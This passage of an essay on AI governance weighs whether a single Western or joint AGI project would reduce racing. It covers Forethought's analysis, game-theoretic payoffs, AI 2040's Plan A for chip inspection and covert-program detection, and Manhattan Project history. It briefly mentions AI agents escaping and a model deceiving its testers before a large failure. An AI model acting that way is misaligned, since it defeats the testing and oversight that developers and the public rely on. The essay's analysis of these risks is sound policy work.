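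AI also lacks a long record of small accidents. French operators report about 12,000 events a year, 600 to 800 of them significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that such incidents often reveal the conditions that can lead to serious accidents. American airlines in the 1980s had 87 reported incidents per million departures but only about three accidents, so investigators had almost 30 incidents to study for every accident.

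AI companies also get warnings that lead to repairs, such as the escapes by OpenAI's agents. But a reactor valve that sticks this year will stick in much the same way next year, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. The most dangerous AI failures might also come without warning, since a model that could deceive its testers might cause no small incidents before a large one. Hausman's assumption that the risk of catastrophe follows the rate of minor failures is therefore less reliable for AI than for reactors.

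Without a merger, governments could require every frontier developer to help pay for damage that any of them causes, as reactor owners do. This would give Anthropic a direct interest in OpenAI's security. The scheme would work for break-ins and outages, but it would do little to prevent a disaster that cost more than all the companies together could pay, because none of them would expect to cover the full loss. Peer review would be harder to copy, since AI companies already limit what their embedded evaluators can see.

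Regulators' power to stop work is the feature of nuclear power and aviation that carries over least well to AI. The NRC can close a reactor, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, though only after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. No American agency has comparable authority over a training run, and the draft bill that Anthropic shared with congressional staff would have allowed a halt only in extreme cases. Without that authority, the mechanism Hausman proposes doesn't apply, because an unsafe model can keep earning money.

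A joint project would need such an inspector as much as a company does. It could also have its own schedules and targets, as the Space Shuttle did even without a domestic rival, and the airlines Madsen studied were at most risk when they were close to a target. However, the governments that own the project would also appoint its inspectors. The FAA and the early NRC were too close to the companies they regulated, although they did not own them. Inspectors from a member state that does not run the laboratory, or from a state outside the project, would have less reason to overlook a problem.

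## One Western project: which causes of racing would remain

A single Western project would leave China outside. In a note published by Forethought in December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked how much racing such a project would end. They describe the note as rough and tentative, but it usefully separates racing between companies, between teams inside the merged project, and between the United States and China.

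### Companies and teams

Merging would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be modest, because governments might have curbed that race anyway by regulating separate companies. A merger would also end the kind of race to the top that Amodei describes. For example, rival companies would no longer look for flaws in each other's models.

Teams inside the project could still race each other. Suppose the project can afford one very large training run next year, and three teams propose different designs. Each team has a reason to show strong results early and leave the slow safety tests until later. Their manager could require the tests before choosing a design, whereas nobody can impose that on three separate companies without a law. Racing inside the project should therefore be easier to control than racing between companies, provided the manager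 wants to control it.

### Six reasons to race

How much racing a merger ends depends on what was causing it.

| Cause of racing | If Western companies merge | If China joins too |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Ends between members, but Chinese products still compete | Mostly ends |
| Investors | No rival company to fear, but they still want returns | Same, unless governments pay |
| Competition for researchers | Ends between members | Mostly ends |
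| Prestige | Moves to teams and to the country | Remains |
| Military advantage | Remains | May shrink, if members trust the controls |
| Fear of a rival's values | Remains | May shrink, if each member has a real say |

Merging Western AI companies would do the most to reduce competition for profit and researchers, although a German firm could still buy AI from China's DeepSeek. Pressure from investors would be harder to remove. MacAskill's proposed project would sell shares to private investors, who would still lose money during a long pause.

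No merger would remove prestige as a motive for racing. Engineers would still want their own design to win, and politicians would want credit for a breakthrough before an election. Even if Chinese and American scientists shared a laboratory, each government might want its own people to make a breakthrough first.

Military advantage gives governments a reason to race, whoever owns the laboratories. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because building carries the lower risk. If a merged project were safer, that risk would fall further, strengthening the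 case for going ahead.

Governments also race because they fear a rival's values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman point out that Chinese and Russian leaders can read such statements too and have reason to find them threatening.

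A Western project would also face open rivals besides China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Most are probably too far behind to affect the pace of the race, and the strongest outsider would almost certainly be Chinese.

### A longer lead, or a faster China

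Hadshar and Davidson agree that pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more room to slow down, but this depends on whether China speeds up too.

Suppose that Western companies are 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. If merging cuts the Western time to 18 months, the lead grows from six months to twelve, and the project could spend much of that time on safety. But if China responds by merging its own developers and cuts its time to 22 months, the lead shrinks to four months, two months less than before either side merged.

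Hadshar and Davidson expect a visible national project to provoke a response like this. Beijing might also try harder to steal the model weights, or slow the project down by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Even with a long lead, the project might not pause. A president who had persuaded Congress to pay for the project in order to beat China would have trouble explaining six months without a training run. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that merging could therefore make a pause less likely even if it lengthened the lead.

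*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a similar problem. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it, so a Western lead could allow the United States to pause without leading China to do the same. States in the model also race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Beijing would take a huge American program as a sign that American officials think it is.

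A measured lead can also overstate how far behind a rival is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a competitor can train a model on a stronger model's answers, or steal the weights. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined attack by the most capable states. One project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but it would also be a more attractive target.

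### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" predicts that merging Western projects would intensify racing with China. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival developer would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, the public would get worse access to advanced AI, and the project would be closely tied to the US government. Designers could add checks and balances, but a project with enough power might ignore them.

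They are much more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would help. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version they like, a single project would only pretrain models and test their safety, and private companies would adapt and sell models nearly as strong as its best. In another, several companies would keep developing models, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one.

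Their conclusion depends on governments being able to regulate several companies well, which they list as an assumption that could be wrong. That assumption looks weaker in late 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), President Trump has resisted tighter rules because he thinks a slowdown could help Chinese firms. So rivalry with China, which a Western merger cannot remove, also hinders the regulation that could make a merger unnecessary. This strengthens the case for merging only a little, because a president who won't slow private companies for fear of helping China may not slow a national project either.

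Hadshar and Davidson could also be wrong about China's response. If China lacks the chips to speed up much, merging would lengthen the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, though he has an interest in saying that American chip controls work.

They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent has more reason to accept a concentration of power in return for less racing, if merging would reduce racing.

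### Would a long lead be safe?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a long lead would provide the time its supporters want. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could steal the project's work, the lead would disappear. Otherwise, China would have a reason to attack the data centers before the project succeeded.

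The United States would escape this trap only if Beijing did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or still expected to win. But the argument for racing depends on Beijing understanding what superintelligence means, and Katzke and Futerman think the data centers would be too large to hide. If Beijing still expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

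An attack on a nuclear power is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that seems as harmless as software research, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely once one side's AI was visibly improving itself. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable at that same point, so the danger of holding a lead could be greatest when the lead was most useful.

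Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could use part of that lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries do best if both hold back. They illustrate this with a game in which each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that is sure its rival will hold back should also hold back, because it would score 10 instead of 2.

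If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a country needs only about 11 percent confidence that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. But the required confidence depends on the scores. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would need more than 50 percent confidence.

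Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less optimistic scores and say that only their order matters. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is now worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + 2p. Racing is therefore worth more unless a country is certain that its rival will hold back (p = 1).

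Their case for restraint therefore also requires that agreements make cheating visible and leave the cheater worse off, and that one country's restraint make the other less likely to race. They argue that racing could be self-fulfilling, because a country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. If they are right, announcing a national project to beat China could start a race with China.

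### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The task force will coordinate federal work and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Trump gave it the job of keeping the United States in the lead, though it will not do research itself and so is not a national AI project. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A merged Western project that answered to the same government would probably get similar instructions.

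The United States has also tried to slow China down. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need licenses to ship those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

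Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that avoids slowing itself and tries to slow its competitors. American policy that autumn fit both parts, but not consistently. Washington still licensed sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip to China, and Trump put off tougher limits before his trip there. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

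The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that American opponents of a pause have cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That plan shows a Chinese company's ambition, but not necessarily its government's. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. A government racing to AGI would probably buy every chip it could, unless it worried more about depending on American suppliers than about falling behind.

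In September the US and Chinese governments also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told Voice of America that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notice. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

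Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, while Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

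These talks deal with accidents and weapons, and neither government has offered to slow development. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American labs had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that further safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Xi and Trump expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the two countries to retaliate against each other more often after the new Congress convenes in January.

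## AI 2040's Plan A: covert programs and a slowdown without a merger

When two rival governments agree to slow down, each has to worry that the other is still building in secret. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose model put the effect of Amodei's 60-day wait at about four months, examines this problem in unusual detail in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The existing companies keep developing AI and dozens of others catch up with them, so Plan A offers much of what a joint project promises without a merger.

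*AI 2040* recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that it will happen. In its scenario, American leaders make wise choices, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### How Plan A would slow the race

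The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Washington proposes the deal after several alarming AI releases. The team thinks China would plausibly accept because it has similar fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would favor it.

The two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each country sends inspectors to check. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The owners move their chips to licensed sites, where inspectors from the other country can install monitoring devices. Alexander thinks the devices need another year or two of development.

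The next step is to make AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone can then see almost anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. A government that dislikes a line of research can propose banning it.

Finally, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level then work on alignment inside guarded data centers for several years, until people trust AI enough to let it become more capable.

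If OpenAI found a way to train a model at half the usual cost today, it could get months ahead. Under Plan A, Alibaba could read about the method and use it too, and neither company could exceed the ceiling, so OpenAI would gain much less by skipping a safety test to finish first. This fits Gan's model, in which labs that immediately publish every discovery lose their reason to race.

There are three objections to this. Companies would still gain some advantage from being first with a new method, even if others could copy it a few weeks later. Publication also may not slow research much, because AI researchers have long shared their work without being told to. A critic on the forum LessWrong, discussing *AI 2040*, points out that Google published the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models. Finally, it is unclear who would pay for expensive research that rivals could use for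 free. The *AI 2040* team has asked for a model of how Plan A would affect AI companies' valuations and profit margins.

### Chips within the other side's reach

Either government could still break the deal and use all its chips to race. To discourage this, AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine. Each side would place its newest data centers where the other could destroy them. If Beijing broke the deal, Washington could destroy the chips Beijing needed to win, and vice versa.

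In the scenario, for example, China builds thousands of data centers in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction appears in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), does not think Canadian voters would agree to be a soft target. MacAskill's shutdown switches would serve a similar purpose inside a joint project without needing missiles or a third country's consent.

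The threat covers only chips that the other side can find, so it would not apply to a covert program. A strike on a data center, like any preventive attack, could also start a war.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, has a different worry, which he calls "dry tinder". Plan A lets the world build an enormous number of chips and relies on rules to keep them away from the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, dozens of frontier companies could quickly redirect their chips, and the race could restart with more companies and more chips than before. The team's main answer is the threat of destruction. But *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which a team member posted the day after the launch, also describes a version that would limit the number of chips instead, and concedes that this would be easier to enforce.

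### Many companies instead of one

The team wants many developers mainly because it fears concentrated power. Even if a company aligned its AI, one person or a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. *AI 2040* makes this point about companies, but a joint project would have the same problem unless its members could restrain whoever ran it. To limit that power, MacAskill's project relies on voting rules, switches and divided keys, while Plan A relies on several countries having AI of similar strength.

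The team also doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead, or would slow down alone if it had one. This is a stronger objection to a Western merger, which would need a large lead and a willingness to slow down alone, than to a merger that included China. Having several developers makes it easier to check AI systems. In Alexander's account, AI from other companies and countries watches what each system does inside its data center. A single project would have to check its systems with its own models, which might share the same faults.

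These are reasons to worry about a single project, but they don't show that Plan A would work better than a good one. The scenario's four main alternatives to Plan A are sabotaging Chinese AI, spending an American lead on safety, racing, and shutting development down. The post on further work lists another plan that might compete with Plan A, "CERN for AI", in which an international project does frontier work and governments keep everyone else well behind. It suggests that someone write this plan out as a scenario, because nobody has worked through the rival plans in nearly as much depth as Plan A.

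The team's confidence in its plan is limited too. It announced *AI 2040* as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that team members put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo also gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A does happen.

A complete halt might be safer, and one author wrote in the launch discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". Nate Soares, who wants such a halt, told Mowshowitz's readers he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and then press on. He thinks the attempt might still produce evidence that would persuade leaders to stop.

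The team rejects a halt mainly because it expects any deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before both countries let them lapse, and the Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years. If a deal will probably last ten or twenty years, its members need to finish the safety work in that time. A joint project would also need a treaty, so it would face the same limit.

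### What a country could hide

The team measures computing power in H100 equivalents, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of that computing power is used for AI research and development.

AI 2040 estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States also carries out its part well. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, or about 0.75 percent of the scenario's total. Alexander uses a round 1.5 percent, which is close to the worst case. In the branch where China does cheat, AI 2040 assumes a smaller program of about 500,000 H100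 equivalents.

These figures depend heavily on when the hiding starts. A government that saw a deal coming three years ahead could set chips aside before anyone was counting carefully. Team members also think covert programs would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI had automated much of AI research, because a small number of chips could then do more.

Having fewer chips slows a program, but by less than the cut in chips. The team's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power would make the period of rapid self-improvement take six times as long, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today. Alexander reports the team's overall result that a hidden program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

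Some readers found this hard to believe, because the hidden program could read all the published research and, without the deal, the leading companies would have been only about a year from superintelligence. But the program would also need enough chips to use that research. If a training run kept 20 million chips busy for three months, a program with 500,000 chips would need ten years to repeat it. The governments in the scenario therefore steer companies toward progress that comes from bigger training runs, and they prefer methods that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a small program.

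The argument fails if somebody discovers a method that needs few chips. In a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that such leaps have been rare and that Plan A would not make them more likely. The critic who mentioned Google's research thinks one will probably happen and wants governments to restrict publication. But if both governments then had such a method, each could run it in secret, and counting chips would no longer reassure either. So Plan A depends on future AI still needing many chips, as does any joint project that would enforce a ban by monitoring chips, such as MAGIC.

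Inspectors would begin the search for a covert program by looking for missing chips. They would compare factory and sales records with the chips they found in data centers, and spies would look for the rest. In the worst case the team worked through, China builds its program under a hydroelectric dam, presumably to hide its electricity use. Later in the 2030s, the scenario adds reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can search private records without revealing them. By 2040, these tools make the team very confident that no covert program exists. The team thinks ordinary methods alone would also very likely find a program of this size, but it is less sure.

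Brendan Halstead led this modeling, according to Timewell (2026), and the team was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September. Team members had different intuitions about covert programs and remain substantially uncertain, according to the post on further work. No country has tried to hide chips from an inspection system like this one, so the numbers are careful guesses.

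The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert program would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader on its blog objects that China might gain from slowing the United States even if its secret program never won. The objection is reasonable because a program with little chance of winning could still be useful as insurance. The deal therefore has to impose serious penalties for getting caught as well as make victory unlikely.

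### How long a joint project could pause

A joint project can pause only while it keeps its lead, and the team's estimates suggest how long it could stay ahead of a hidden rival. The longest possible pause, L, is the number of months the largest undetected program would need to reach the project's current level.

L depends on how far the hidden program is behind the project and how much more slowly it works. Suppose it is behind by three months of the project's work. If it has a tenth of the project's computing power, it works six times more slowly, so L is 3 × 6 = 18 months. The team's range for this slowdown is 3.5 to 8 times, which gives an L of about 10 to 24 months.

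The programs that the team thinks China could hide would be much smaller. A program with a hundredth of the project's computing power might be slowed by another factor of six, making it 36 times slower. L would then be 108 months, or nine years. This is a rough extension, because the team made its estimate for a single tenfold cut, and the same range would put L anywhere from three to sixteen years.

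| Hidden program's computing power | Speed compared with the project | Longest pause | After stealing one month's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the project's | 6 times slower | 18 months | 12 months |
| A hundredth of the project's | 36 times slower | 9 years | 6 years |

Theft shortens the pause more when the thief's own research is slow. The smaller program would need three years to produce results that the project could produce in a month, so stealing them would take three years off the pause. If the program stole the trained weights and could run them, it would catch up immediately and L would be zero. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying the weights would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Plan A's data centers would have connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for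 storage devices.

Training on a stronger model's answers would also shorten the pause, without any theft. The team has some safeguards against this but wants better ways to limit how much a copier could gain. A joint project would have the same problem if it sold access to its best model, but not if it kept the model inside the laboratory.

A covert program that drew level would not have won yet, because the joint project would still have far more chips and could restart after nine years and pull ahead again. But the project would then have to go through the most dangerous stage with a rival beside it, which the pause was supposed to prevent. Its leaders also wouldn't know L, because they wouldn't know about the program. They could only estimate the largest program that inspectors might have missed, and a cautious government would plan for the worst case. By contrast, an open competitor,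 such as China outside a Western project, could have enough chips to draw level in months.

### Would a merger make hiding harder?

Under any such deal, inspectors have to check that known data centers are doing only what their owners declared, and that nobody has a secret one. A joint project makes the first check easier because, if only the project may train frontier models, any very large training run elsewhere breaks the rules. Plan A's inspectors would have to decide whether many companies' models were under the ceiling, and a company could dispute the result. The exception in MacAskill's treaty, which lets members train large models with approval, would bring back some of this difficulty.

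Finding hidden chips is about equally hard with or without a merger. A merger would not reveal chips under a dam, so a joint project would need the same factory inspections and sales records as Plan A. It would need them for as long as the ban lasted, because ordinary AI services would still use many chips outside the project.

If a joint project kept its methods secret, a covert rival would start further behind than under Plan A, because it would lack knowledge as well as chips. But scientists from member countries would learn those methods and might take them home without the other members knowing. Under Plan A, everyone can assume that a covert program has read all the research, so inspectors know how much it could know. A joint project could lose years of its lead in one undetected theft and keep planning its pause as if it still had them.

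A merger could also give governments more reason to cheat. Under Plan A, China keeps its own companies at the frontier, so it would be about level with the United States if the deal collapsed. In a joint project with its main laboratory abroad, China could suddenly lose access, and a secret program would protect it against that. Dividing the data centers among the members would reduce that fear, but it would also leave each member with chips it could seize and scientists who knew how to use them.

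## The Manhattan Project: a joint project that did not stop

Even if inspectors kept every rival years behind, the leaders of a joint AI project would still have to choose to slow down. The Manhattan Project lost its original reason for hurrying before it had built a bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, there was strong evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The work continued, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

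### How two programs became one

Britain had its own atomic program, and its scientists were ahead in theory for a time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that British scientists sent Washington a report in 1941 on how to make a uranium bomb, and that the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British program flew over to find out why nobody had replied. After that the United States fully committed, and spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the first three.

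Roosevelt and Churchill joined the American and British efforts in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the reason that the work would go faster if the two countries pooled their "brains and resources". Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on and review the program of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Its members could in principle have agreed on a smaller program, but the agreement called for finishing "at the earliest moment" and set no conditions for slowing down.

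The merger sped up the work. Ord thinks the United States probably could not have built a bomb during the war without British help, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave contradictory opinions on this. The merger also made secrets harder to keep. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists who came from Britain, told the Soviet Union in detail how to detonate a plutonium bomb.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

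The project's scientists took one danger seriously enough to consider giving up. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, led a group studying a fusion bomb. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, but only at enormous temperatures. Edward Teller, a physicist in the group, realized that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, or heat seawater enough to fuse its hydrogen. If fusion in one patch of air heated the next patch enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

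Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk that the bomb could end humanity. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. According to the writer Pearl Buck, he told Oppenheimer that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of such a disaster. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, Compton's enmity toward Germany was below 1, because he thought a disaster would be worse than losing.

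To answer the question, the physicists had to compare how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air with how fast hot air loses heat as radiation. If fusion supplies heat more slowly than the air loses it, the air soon becomes too cool for fusion to continue.

Teller and two other project scientists set out the full argument in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They found that air would lose more energy than its nitrogen released by reacting at any temperature, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than anyone had reason to expect. The margin shrinks at higher temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much.

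The physicists sounded more confident in some statements than in others that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Emil Konopinski's calculations had settled the question by showing ignition to be "incredibly impossible", according to a transcript quoted by undefined314, a user of a physics forum. But the 1946 report, which Konopinski co-wrote, concludes that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with later bombs, because the first test required extrapolating further from known facts. Later accounts sometimes mention odds of three in a million, but the 1946 calculation gives no probability.

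The date they settled the question is also uncertain. Ord writes that calculations in 1942 quickly convinced Teller and the others, while Bethe credited work at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. Some popular accounts say the scientists finished their report six months before the first test, but the surviving report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943, which historians know only from references. So the physicists had probably satisfied themselves before they tested a bomb, but nobody can be sure they had the whole argument by then.

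Ord praises the Manhattan Project scientists for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but not for how they checked. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He adds that such calculations can go badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a fusion bomb to explode with the force of 5 million tons of TNT, but it was three times as powerful because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The comparison is a little harsh because the ignition report exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty, though this could not protect against a reaction the scientists had missed. Physicists at another American weapons laboratory ruled out ignition much more firmly in 1979.

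The check does not seem to have held up the rest of the project. The scientists could answer the question on paper, and they were in as much danger as the enemy. Because the answer allowed them to continue, they never had to choose between building the bomb and avoiding a serious chance of disaster. If Teller had been right, stopping might not have been enough, because a secret German test could also have set fire to the air, so the Americans would have had to find a way to warn their enemy.

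### Germany drops out of the race

There were good reasons to fear a German bomb. German physicists had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made a key ingredient for reactors, according to HistoryNet. But in 1942, as the Americans moved from research to building, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort to prioritize.

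The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was going nowhere. Groves replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

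A rule that the project must stop once Germany was out of the race would therefore have required someone to judge how much evidence was enough. Groves had a reason to demand a lot, because Germany might destroy London if he was wrong. He was also responsible for finishing the bomb. Governments that suspect a covert AI program would have the same difficulty, since inspectors can find a hidden data center but can't easily prove that there isn't one.

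Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, seems to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on the grounds that Germany had abandoned its project. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that the whole purpose of his being there ended when this became clear. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He wrote the account about 40 years later, and he had left his wife behind in Poland, so the news about Germany may not have been his only reason.

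Rotblat also recalled why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

### Protests after the German surrender

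Germany surrendered in May 1945, which ended any remaining fear of a German bomb. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that fear of Germany had been the main reason American scientists had pushed to develop the bomb on such a scale. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan because they expected it to start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island instead.

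The Franck Report, by the project's best-known critics, asked the government to delay using or revealing the bomb, but not to stop building it. If international control looked unlikely, the report favored keeping the bomb hidden for as long as possible while development continued, to increase the American head start. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome that head start, and eight to ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard.

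The government's advisers considered a demonstration of the bomb and rejected it. A panel of four scientists reluctantly concluded that no harmless demonstration would make Japan surrender. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the panel as the link between the scientists and the policy makers. All four members, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had leading roles in building the bomb.

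Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, then tried to reach President Truman directly. An early version of his petition, which Atomic Archive publishes as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July 1945 and had 69 co-signers. It argued that the danger of an atomic attack had passed with Germany's defeat, and that bombing Japan could not be justified at least until Japan knew the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them.

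By then the project had tested a bomb, on 16 July in New Mexico, about ten weeks after the German surrender. Ord writes that the petition never reached Truman and that its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories. Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves had been looking for a way to counter Szilard since early July, when the FBI was already following Szilard.

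### What kept the work going

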